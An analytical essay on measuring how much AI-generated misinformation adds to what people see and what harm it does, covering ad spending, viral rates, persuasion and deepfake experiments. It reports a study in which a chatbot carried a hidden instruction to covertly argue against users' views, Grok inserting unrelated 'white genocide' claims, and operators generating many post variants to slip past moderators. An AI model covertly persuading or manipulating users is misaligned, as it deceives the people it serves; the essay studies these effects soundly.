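Someone who wants people to believe that a flood hit Warsaw yesterday can generate a video of one with AI. Without AI, they could have put a false caption on real footage of another flood. If the AI video gets only the views that the mislabelled footage would have got, it replaces one piece of misinformation with another. If the person would otherwise have posted nothing, the video adds to the misinformation in circulation, and people watch it either by spending more time online or in place of accurate posts.

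The table starts with a feed that has 1,000 views on a topic, including 100 views of misinformation, and follows 25 views of AI fakes through these cases.

| Case | Views of AI fakes | Views of other misinformation | Views of accurate posts | AI share of misinformation | Misinformation's share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0% | 10% |
| AI fakes replace other fakes | 25 | 75 | 900 | 25% | 10% |
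| AI fakes replace accurate posts | 25 | 100 | 875 | 20% | 12.5% |
| People spend more time watching | 25 | 100 | 900 | 20% | 12.2% |

The AI share is highest in the row where AI does not change how much misinformation people see. The share could rise to 60% or 90% while total misinformation stayed at 10%, as long as each AI fake replaced one made without AI. A rising AI share shows that the people who make misinformation are changing their tools, but they may not be reaching more viewers.

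Reality is presumably a mixture. Let $d$ be the share of the AI fakes' views that other misinformation would otherwise have drawn. The counterfactual $V_0$ is then $d \times V_{AI}$, and the views that AI added are

$$V_{AI} - V_0 = V_{AI}(1 - d)$$

If viewers look for a particular false story and take whatever version they find, $d$ is close to 1. If an app puts the AI video in a feed slot that any other post might have filled, $d$ is roughly the feed's misinformation share, which is 10% here, so 90% of the AI views would be additional. Most of the argument over AI's contribution is about the size of $d$, although few people describe it in those terms.

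In October 2025, misinformation made up 25% of TikTok views on the five topics Science Feedback studied, and AI-made misinformation accounted for 6 of those 25 percentage points. Without AI, the share would still have been 25% if viewers had watched other misinformation instead, 19% if they had watched accurate posts, and about 20% (19 out of 94) if they had watched the remaining posts in their usual proportions. AI therefore added between zero and six percentage points, or more if the fact-checkers missed some AI videos. On YouTube, AI-made misinformation made up 2.3% of views, while the total share of misinformation had risen by 3.8 points since the spring, so the AI videos the fact-checkers counted can't explain the whole rise.

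### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In the formula's terms, they think $d$ is close to 1.

They argue that a larger supply of misinformation raises consumption only if supply was short or people wanted misinformation they couldn't find, and see no evidence of either. False stories were free and plentiful before AI, and most went unnoticed. People who consume a lot of misinformation have no special access to it. They trust institutions less or are more partisan than others, so they go looking for it. Conspiracy theories fit this account because they are easy to find in every country but more popular in the more corrupt ones.

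People's limited attention also restricts how much AI adds, because misinformation has no effect until somebody sees it. A campaign that makes a thousand articles instead of ten still has to get someone to read them, and Simon, Altay and Mercier consider reaching people the real bottleneck. They say the same of personalised misinformation, since generative AI can tailor a message to a reader but doesn't improve the systems that deliver it.

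They also doubt that better-looking fakes will change much. People have used Photoshop to make convincing false images for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggle more with real pictures taken out of context. AI can also improve accurate news. They argue that because accurate news is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

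Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, revisited the question after the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted flood of AI deception had not decided any of them. They argue that crude fakes persist because slowing down a video or simply lying is already "good enough", since the audience cares about the story a fake supports, not how well it was made. They also point out that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and that these sources would lose their audience if a competitor caught them using AI to deceive.

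This is a strong argument, and the evidence on exposure mostly supports it for political news in rich democracies. One weakness is that limited attention caps how much people watch but doesn't determine how they divide their time between true and false content, so AI fakes could take views from accurate posts without anyone spending more time online.

The figure of 20 to 100 also depends on a narrow definition of misinformation. If misinformation is a share $m$ of what people see, the same percentage gain in appeal brings reliable content $(1-m)/m$ times as many extra views as misinformation. That ratio is 99 when $m$ is 1% and 19 when $m$ is 5%, about the range Simon, Altay and Mercier give. It is only 3 for TikTok's health and political videos, where Science Feedback put $m$ at 25%. If a tool raised the appeal of misinformation there by four times the percentage it raised that of accurate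 videos, misinformation's share would rise.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere. Simon and Altay go further and expect cheaper production to help people who fabricate content more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and more money to begin with. They doubt that this matters much, because people's limited attention would still restrict how much fabricated content they see.

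### Where supply may still be short

Before generative AI, running a large influence operation took many people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about two and a half per person. One person with a chatbot could now write the team's weekly output in a day or two. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that such operations could now be run extremely cheaply, and at a quality that was impossible in 2016.

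Labour does not seem to have been what held the agency back. Its posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, so 100 times as many posts, each with as many views as before, would still have been only 0.4%. But Haugen also described how volume could help. An operator can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past moderators. If moderators stop 95% of posts, an operator who makes ten versions will usually get none or one through, while one who makes 1,000 will get about 50 through. Those 50 would compete for many of the same viewers, so their combined audience would be much less than 50 times that of a single post.

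The supply argument is probably weakest for smaller languages. A Russian operation that wanted to post in Slovak used to need people who wrote good Slovak, and they are much scarcer than English speakers. Now it can use a language model instead. Simon and Altay themselves expect AI content to have more influence where few other messages circulate, which is the case for many subjects in a small language.

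AI video also lets a faker show events for which no footage exists, such as a particular candidate confessing to a crime. A false caption needs existing footage that more or less fits the story. For a generic scene, such as a flood or a crowd, old footage will usually do.

### How far AI posts travel

If AI fakes attract more attention than other fakes, they can add views even when they replace other fakes one for one. Chrysidis and colleagues compared their success using the CONVEX data on posts that X users had flagged. For each month they added up every post's likes, reposts and replies and called the top 1% viral. They then calculated

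$$R = \frac{\text{a type's share of the viral posts}}{\text{its share of all the posts}}$$

If $R$ is 1, a type goes viral as often as its numbers predict.

| Type | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AI posts were clearly more likely to go viral, but they were still a minority of viral posts. Multiplying each type's ratio by its share of the data gives AI roughly 25% of viral images and real pictures with misleading captions 55%. For video, the figures are about 16% and 73%. The ratio for any one month is unreliable because 1% of some 66,000 image entries is only about 20 a month since May 2023.

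$R$ probably overstates AI's advantage in views, because the score consists mostly of likes and AI posts collect a lot of them. The misleading posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied received about 969 million likes and 137 million reposts. After they controlled for the type of media, the month, and the account's followers, age and verification, AI posts got 34% more likes than the others but only about 10% more views.

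If every AI post in their data had replaced an ordinary misleading post from a similar account, AI would have added only the extra 10%, which is about 9% of the AI posts' views, and $d$ would be 0.91. Weighting by views raises the AI share of the misleading posts only slightly, from 5.06% to about 5.5%.

Even the 10% may partly come from how users flag posts. AI posts wait longer for their first note. If an AI fake needs a bigger audience than a miscaptioned photograph before someone notices it, the flagged AI posts will be unusually popular, and less popular ones will be missing from the data. But AI fakes so good that nobody flags them are missing too, however many people saw them.

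### Propaganda sites and influence operations

*Generative propaganda* addresses the counterfactual more directly by following DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia, before and after it began using generative AI to produce articles. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people judged articles from both periods, and the AI-assisted ones were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

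This is good evidence that AI lets a propagandist produce more without making each article less persuasive. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, since the site's budget or instructions could have changed at the same time. Neither result measures audience size. If DCWeekly doubled its output but its readers spent the same time there, they would have read different articles but no more disinformation in total. AI did add exposure if the wider range of subjects brought in new readers.

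The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), counts whole operations of what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). EEAS (2026) found that these operations had targeted more than a hundred countries in the previous year. It recorded 540 incidents in 2025, on about 10,500 channels and websites, and 27% of the incidents involved AI-generated content, according to European Strategic Autonomy Monitor's *EEAS 4th FIMI Threat Report operationalises EU deterrence posture* (2026).

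The 27% is a share of incidents, and one incident can include many posts. An operation that spreads 200 human-written false articles and one cloned voice counts as an incident with AI. If all incidents had the same number of posts, and AI made a fifth of the posts in the incidents that used it, the AI share of all posts would be about 5%.

Beyond the Horizon's *EEAS FIMI Report Infographic* reports 259% growth in synthetic content in 2025 but doesn't specify what was counted. If it was incidents involving AI, they rose from about 41 to 146, while the EEAS's total rose only from 505 in its previous report to 540. Incidents without AI would then have fallen from about 464 to 394, which is roughly what we would expect if AI were replacing other methods rather than adding incidents. But the EEAS can investigate only as many incidents as its analysts have time for, so its total might stay near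 500 even if the real number had doubled.

AI companies also report on influence operations that use their products, and they can see what the operators asked the AI to do. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, described five covert operations and rated none above the second step on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads. This supported the sceptics at the time, but the report covers early tools. Companies also can't see operators who run downloadable models on their own computers, so the number of accounts they ban could fall because operators have moved elsewhere.

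### Adverts, where somebody records the spending

American political advertising is one of the few areas with a regular count of AI content, a known total to compare it with, and a figure from before AI was common. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives its first count for the 2026 midterms, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September update. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites Poynter for the $187 million.

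| Count | Ads | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |
| Midterms as a whole | | $187 million | |

Despite the steep rise, the $137 million was only about 2% of political ad spending. The total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The two figures are from slightly different dates and may not cover exactly the same ads.

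The project says its count is too low. Its staff look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports of AI ads, and watch for AI visuals while they track ads. They probably catch most of the striking deepfakes, because the victims complain and reporters write about them. They will miss an AI-written script or an AI-generated handshake. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% said they used AI for work at least once a week, so AI may have had some part in most of the $7 billion. If the project had found only a third of the ads with visible AI, their true share would still be about 6%. The staff may also have looked harder in 2026 than in 2024, which would exaggerate the growth.

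The share of ads with a disclaimer has fallen, perhaps because advertisers have become less open about using AI, or because the project's staff have become better at finding ads that don't disclose it. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), who help run the project, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

An AI-generated ad isn't necessarily false. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) mentions an ad that attacked Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game, which nobody would take for real footage. Other ads use AI in place of stock footage, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The same article describes an ad by Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI version of his opponent, James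 Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented speech. PolitiFact reports other ads in which a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". The $137 million spent on AI-made ads would include all of these, so it can't be read as spending on misinformation.

The money spent on AI ads doesn't measure what AI added, because most of it presumably paid for airtime that the campaigns would have bought anyway and filled with another ad. Without AI, Paxton's campaign might have used a real clip of Talarico cut to mislead, so AI would have changed the technique but not the amount of deception. If the campaign would instead have run a fair attack ad, AI added a deceptive one. Spending data can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers could estimate how much deception AI added by rating how misleading a random sample of AI ads was and comparing them with the same sponsors'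 other ads, or with their ads from 2024.

The ads expose a gap in the sceptics' argument. Simon and Altay treat attention as the bottleneck and expect deceptive AI content to come mainly from sources that people don't trust. But a campaign can pay for attention, and its supporters trust the candidate. Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in the October count, and many of their viewers were probably Republicans. Simon and Altay can fairly reply that politicians deceived their own voters long before AI, and that this deception matters more than the tools used for it. These figures don't measure whether the ads changed any votes.

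### Designs that could isolate the added part

Researchers can't observe a world without AI, but they can look for places and times in which people's access to it suddenly rose or fell. They would then have to measure the total amount of misinformation, because they can't estimate $d$ from the count of AI-generated items alone.

The release of a new model, or of free access to one, is such a moment. In the CONVEX data, notes about AI images rose after OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 3 to free ChatGPT users in August 2024 and again after those users got its successor in April 2025. Notes about AI videos jumped after the releases of Sora 2, from OpenAI, and Veo 3.1, from Google. If AI fakes rise by $\Delta A$ after a release and all misinformation rises by $\Delta M$, then

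$$1 - d = \frac{\Delta M}{\Delta A}$$

For example, if AI fakes went from 100 to 250 a week and the total went from 1,000 to 1,060, then 60 of the 150 extra AI fakes would be an addition and $d$ would be 0.6 (90/150). In CONVEX, the number of notes on edited media stayed fairly stable while the number on AI media multiplied, which suggests some addition. But notes are a poor measure of the total, because their number depends on how many people write them. News coverage of a new model also makes note writers more alert to AI, so they might flag more AI posts even if the number of AI posts stayed the same.

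Timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. The Louvre theft happened within weeks of the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 in autumn 2025, and it would have set off a wave of fakes in any year. Comparing days instead of months would help, as would comparing images with plain text, since a new image generator shouldn't directly affect false posts that have no picture.

Producers also adopt AI at different times, as DCWeekly did, and researchers can use those who haven't yet adopted it as a comparison group. The standard calculation, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among the others from the change among the adopters:

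$$\text{effect} = (\text{adopters}_{after} - \text{adopters}_{before}) - (\text{others}_{after} - \text{others}_{before})$$

This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a war that sends more readers to all propaganda sites. It assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way without AI, which is doubtful if the most ambitious sites adopt AI first.

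The calculation also goes wrong when the groups compete for the same readers. Suppose that the sites with AI go from 100,000 views a month to 130,000, and that the sites without it fall from 100,000 to 85,000 because some of their readers switched. The formula gives an effect of 45,000 views, although total views rose by only 15,000, because it includes the substitution that researchers are trying to exclude. Comparing audiences that hardly overlap would avoid this. If a voice-cloning tool added Slovak a year before Hungarian, for instance, researchers could compare how misinformation changed in the two languages over that year.

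Laws and company decisions can restrict AI as suddenly as a release makes it available. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in spring 2023, and OpenAI closed its Sora app shortly before the AI share of EDMO's fact-checks dropped in April 2026. If total misinformation had fallen along with the AI share, that would suggest AI had been adding misinformation that would not have circulated otherwise. EDMO's count of fact-checks can't show whether the total fell, because it mostly reflects how many staff the fact-checkers have.

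American election law varies more. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The most common requirement is a disclaimer. Researchers could compare ads in neighbouring states before and after one of them introduced its law, but they would need a way of finding AI ads that doesn't rely on the disclaimers. Suppose two states had 20 AI ads each, and staff spotted every labelled ad and half of the unlabelled ones. They would find 20 in a state where the law made everyone label their ads, and 10 in a state with no law and no labels. The law would appear to have doubled the number of AI ads. Even if it had cut them to 15, staff would still count more than in the state next door.

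## From views to effects

Even if researchers used one of these designs to show that AI had added exactly a million views of false claims about vaccines, they still wouldn't know whether anyone had skipped a vaccination as a result. Some viewers would have spotted the fake or scrolled past it. Others would have already agreed with the claim, so it wouldn't have changed their minds, and some would have believed it for a day and then forgotten it.

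Inferring misinformation's effects from the harm that followed is no more reliable. In spring 2020 methanol poisoning made almost 6,000 Iranians ill and killed about 800, amid rumours that alcohol protected against COVID-19. The World Health Organization highlighted the poisonings as a clear case of harm from misinformation. But spikes in methanol poisoning are common in Iran, where people can't legally buy ordinary alcohol, and later research suggested that most of the victims had been drinking for pleasure or escape, as Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) explains. The rumours probably played some part, but we can't tell from the death toll how large it was.

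### People exposed, times the change in each

The usual way to estimate the effect is a multiplication:

$$\text{total effect} = N \times \Delta$$

$N$ is the number of people who saw the item, and $\Delta$ is the average effect of seeing it. Researchers can estimate $\Delta$ by showing the item to a random half of a group and comparing their answers with those of the other half. If a false headline reaches 10 million people and lowers the share who intend to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, 150,000 fewer people intend to get vaccinated.

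This estimate assumes that people scrolling on a phone react like participants in an experiment, who have been asked to look, and that the audience resembles those participants. If 8 million of the 10 million had already decided against the vaccine, the headline could change the minds of only the other 2 million, and the loss would be 30,000.

When people see several false headlines, adding up the full effect of each one probably overstates the total, because someone who decided against the vaccine after the second headline can't decide against it again after the fifth. But repetition also makes people more likely to believe a claim, so the sum could instead be too low. Any change in what people intend to do also has to last until they act on it.

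### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

The best example of the method is Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand's 2024 study in *Science* of vaccine content on Facebook. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they did it.

They first estimated $\Delta$ in randomised experiments. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories, some of them known misinformation and some from mainstream outlets, and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health.

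The researchers couldn't test every story on Facebook, so they used the ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 widely viewed vaccine-related links there in the first three months of 2021. They then multiplied each prediction by the number of users who had seen the link, according to Facebook's figures.

The links had 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to those that fact-checkers had flagged as false, according to *Study*, an account from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. False claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points when people saw them, more than the unflagged stories did. Spread over Facebook's 233 million US users, 8.7 million views is about 0.04 views each, which gives an average effect of about 0.06 points per user (0.04 × 1.5), close to the published estimate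 of 0.05. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged ones.

Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of views, $N$. If a view of an unflagged story had two-thirds of the effect of a view of a flagged one, the unflagged stories would have needed 69 times as many views, or about 600 million, to have 46 times the total effect. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

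In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the unflagged stories. A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million people is about 5.3 million lost intentions, so the estimate implies that a little over half of these became missed vaccinations. The researchers had earlier data on how often people act on such intentions, but they did not observe anyone's vaccination. This is the weakest part of the calculation, and most misinformation research has the same problem. A review of 759 studies found that less than 1% looked at what participants later did. Thomas Wood, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that his experiments correct people's false beliefs quite well but don't change how they vote or whether they get vaccinated. If changes in intention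 are as loosely tied to behaviour as changes in belief, 3 million is too high.

Surveys of average beliefs can also miss rare but serious harm. Millions of Americans came across "Pizzagate", the conspiracy theory that Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant, and one of them went there and fired a rifle.

### Applying the sum to AI fakes

Two of the study's findings probably hold for AI content. A few widely seen items can have more effect than thousands that hardly anyone sees. What a headline implied about the vaccine also mattered, whether or not the headline was true, so researchers who count only provably false AI videos could miss the more influential ones.

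The values of $\Delta$ don't carry over to AI videos. The participants read headlines, and nobody can predict from those results how much a convincing "doctor" in a white coat would influence them. The vaccine was also new in early 2021, and many people hadn't made up their minds about it. Viewers of AI videos about an older subject, such as migration, would have firmer opinions.

The flagged stories had a tiny effect partly because Facebook limited the spread of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The result doesn't show that outright falsehoods would be harmless without such limits. An AI fake that nobody flags could spread as freely as the *Tribune* story did.

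The counterfactual also needs its own $\Delta$, because whatever the AI item replaced might have been less convincing:

$$\text{effect of AI} = N_{AI}\,\Delta_{AI} - N_0\,\Delta_0$$

Suppose an AI-generated doctor reaches 10 million people and lowers the share who intend to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, while the same script read by a man in his kitchen would have reached 8 million and lowered the share by 1.2 points. The AI version reduces the number of people who intend to get vaccinated by 150,000. The other version would have reduced it by 96,000, so the effect of using AI is the difference, 54,000. Researchers could measure both values of $\Delta$ in one experiment by showing the two versions to different people.

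### Full Fact's harm ratings

Where nobody has measured $\Delta$, experts can judge how much harm an item might do. Full Fact and the University of Westminster did this for their 112 AI items, rating 46 (41%) as having substantive potential for specific harms and the other 66 as having little or none. They used a harm model from a four-year research project at the university.

The harms fall into eight fields. Some are direct, such as losing money to a scam, following bad health advice or suffering abuse. Others are diffuse, such as changes in attitudes to climate policy, the police or politics in general. The analysts listed one possible outcome that could affect a specific person, eight that could affect individuals of any kind, ten that could affect a particular community, and 39 that could affect a large part of society or all of it. The last group, two-thirds of the total, is the hardest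 to confirm because a change in a whole country's attitudes has many causes.

An item qualifies if it could contribute to harm through repeated exposure to similar claims, so even one with few views can score highly. The ratings describe only potential harm, and the sample wasn't random, so they don't show that 41% of AI fakes in Britain are dangerous. Still, analysts who were looking for harm found little or none in more than half of the items, even though the sampled items probably attract more concern than the average AI fake.

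### What a persuasive chatbot can do

In experiments, chatbots have shifted people's political preferences. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of traditional political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The titles of two 2026 papers give their findings: *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

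A shift of 3.9 points on the scale does not mean that 3.9% of votes change, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. The format may also matter less than it seems. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which tailored messages and long conversations were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

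These experiments measure persuasion in general, and a chatbot can persuade with accurate arguments as well as false ones. AI conversations have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.)

Most of the experiments also pay people to have the conversation, which fixes exposure at 100%. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did not fix exposure this way. They built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.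 The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point (could be zero) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The hidden instruction increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by only 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Both exposure and the effect on those exposed were therefore small. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and when it did, it devoted a median of 54 words to the subject, compared with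 212 in the open conversation.

The conditions were favourable. The researchers picked a subject that touches on jobs and money but on which few people have firm views, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the hidden arguments had still reached only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, but by the end 40% had still never seen an argument. Participants in the group were also more likely than the others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

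A determined company could do more, for example, by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it. It could also be much clumsier, as when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. People soon noticed.

The experiment also measured whether the effect lasted. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which spoke favourably of it to some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the shift remained three weeks later.

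Applying the 21-point figure to a real election requires knowing how many voters have such conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had met a chatbot that openly argued for one side, and it had moved them by 21 points, the average shift across all adults would be about 1.7 points. A shift of that size could decide a close race, but it is close to a worst case, because most people who ask about politics want facts, and opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about basic income.

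### Fakes that work even with a warning

Deepfakes persuade by showing something that appears to have happened. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people discount such a video when they know it's fake. In two of their three experiments, a fictional council official named John Carter seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The researchers made two versions of each video, a real one with an actor and a deepfake with the same script. Before watching, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake.

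The table shows how many participants believed the person was guilty because of what they saw in the video. In the second bribery experiment, 10% of those who watched a version with the confession drowned out also thought Carter was guilty.

| Warning | Bribery, deepfake | Bribery, real video | Meat, deepfake | Meat, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| General | 63% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
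| Specific | 47% | 66% | 56% | 79% |

Without a warning, the bribery deepfake was about as convincing as the real video. The specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's effect. In the experiments that used a specific warning alone, about half of the people who said they believed the warning still relied on the fake when they judged the person. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports similar results from two experiments with a deepfake accusation, in which a specific warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly undid its effect on judgements of guilt.

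These effects are probably larger than those outside the laboratory. Each group in the bribery experiment had only 34 to 48 people, and participants knew nothing about John Carter except what they learned from the video, whereas voters usually know something about a senator. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some participants may have judged Carter as a character in a story, and so treated the fake confession as part of the plot.

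### After the midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in 2026, so the midterms might seem like a test of the ads' effect on real voters. NPR's review afterwards was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). After heavy losses up and down the ballot, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. In March, strategists and experts had thought the ads seemed effective, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

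Both are judgements by people in the business, and election results can't show what effect the ads had. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes, or the ads might have earned him sympathy. Comparing campaigns that used AI with those that didn't wouldn't help much either. Most of the AI ads came from Republican sponsors, so the comparison would mostly reflect Republicans' poor results in general that year.

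The available exposure figures suggest small effects. PolitiFact reported that AI ads against Talarico from one group, Citizens for Sanity, had received about 1.4 million impressions (appearances on a screen) on Facebook by late June. If every impression had reached a different Texas voter, and one in a hundred had changed their vote, the ads would have moved 14,000 votes. In practice, one person often accounts for several impressions, and one in a hundred is a generous assumption. An earlier analysis of 59 randomised experiments found that political ads have small effects whatever the message or audience. The 1.4 million figure does not include views on television or X.

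There is some causal evidence on labels. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants showed voters real and fake videos with AI disclaimers added. The disclaimers made voters pay closer attention but trust the content less, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), which concludes that AI ads may backfire. That conclusion goes beyond the test, which measured the effect of labels. Only 27% of the AI ads that researchers had found by October carried a label, and ads without one could work as well as any others. FiftyPlusOne also suggests that campaigns may want AI videos mainly to excite online supporters and raise money, in which case a study of undecided voters would miss their main effect.

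### Doubt about real evidence

All of these methods measure whether people come to believe something false, but AI fakes can also stop people from believing something true. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called one form of this the *liar's dividend*, in which a person caught on a real recording can say it's fake because everyone knows that convincing deepfakes exist. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander recorded on video giving an unlawful order could say that somebody cloned the voice. This can help the commander even if the judges don't believe it, because the claim still has to be answered.

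Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give the most direct measurement, because some participants were told that a real video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, this cut the share who thought Carter guilty from 90% to 66%. In the influencer experiment, the corresponding share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the difference in average ratings could be due to chance. Falsely calling a recording fake can therefore make people less likely to believe it, but doesn't always.

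Another method is to ask people to sort real videos from AI-generated ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without sound and labelled each one. The share of real clips that people label as AI measures unwarranted doubt, like a detector's false alarm rate. But half the clips were AI-generated, and the question encourages suspicion, so people probably doubt more real clips in such a test than in an ordinary feed.

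*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed replies to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently plotting attacks on civilians. Most people who commented distrusted it, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. The rest mostly judged it by its source and by whether it fitted their politics. People who reject a fake because they dislike what it implies will probably reject a real recording for the same reason, and they can easily justify doing so by claiming it is AI-generated.

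General distrust is harder to measure. In a Marist University poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, but the poll didn't measure whether they had stopped believing real news. An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning on trust. In the bribery experiment, the general warning didn't make people noticeably more likely to call the real video a deepfake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt. The warning seems to have made them less sure of everything they saw.

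Some extra caution is reasonable when fakes are spreading, but when most videos are real, blanket caution mainly leads people to reject real ones. If a viewer sees 95 real clips and five fakes, and begins to reject one clip in ten at random, they will on average reject 19 real clips for every fake. This would look like an improvement in a study that measured only belief in fakes.

### Harm to the people shown

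A deepfake can also hurt the person in it, and the number of viewers is a poor measure of that harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, participants who had read that the video was fake still rated Carter much less suitable for public office than participants who couldn't hear the confession did (1.45 against 0.13 on an unsuitability scale from −3 to 3). For a real official, 500 views among colleagues and neighbours could matter more than a million among strangers.

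The harm doesn't always depend on belief. Sexual or humiliating fakes can distress the person depicted even if every viewer knows that AI made them. Full Fact's ratings include abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour, but they are still judgements of what could happen. Measuring the actual harm would mean asking the people depicted, whose accounts are also limited. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who named a deepfake ad as one reason for his defeat. He can describe how the ad affected him, but he can't know any better than anyone else how many votes he lost because of it.

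## What a credible measurement would require

No study has followed AI-generated misinformation from the views it gets to the harm it does. Researchers and platforms already use most of the methods such a study would need, but separately.

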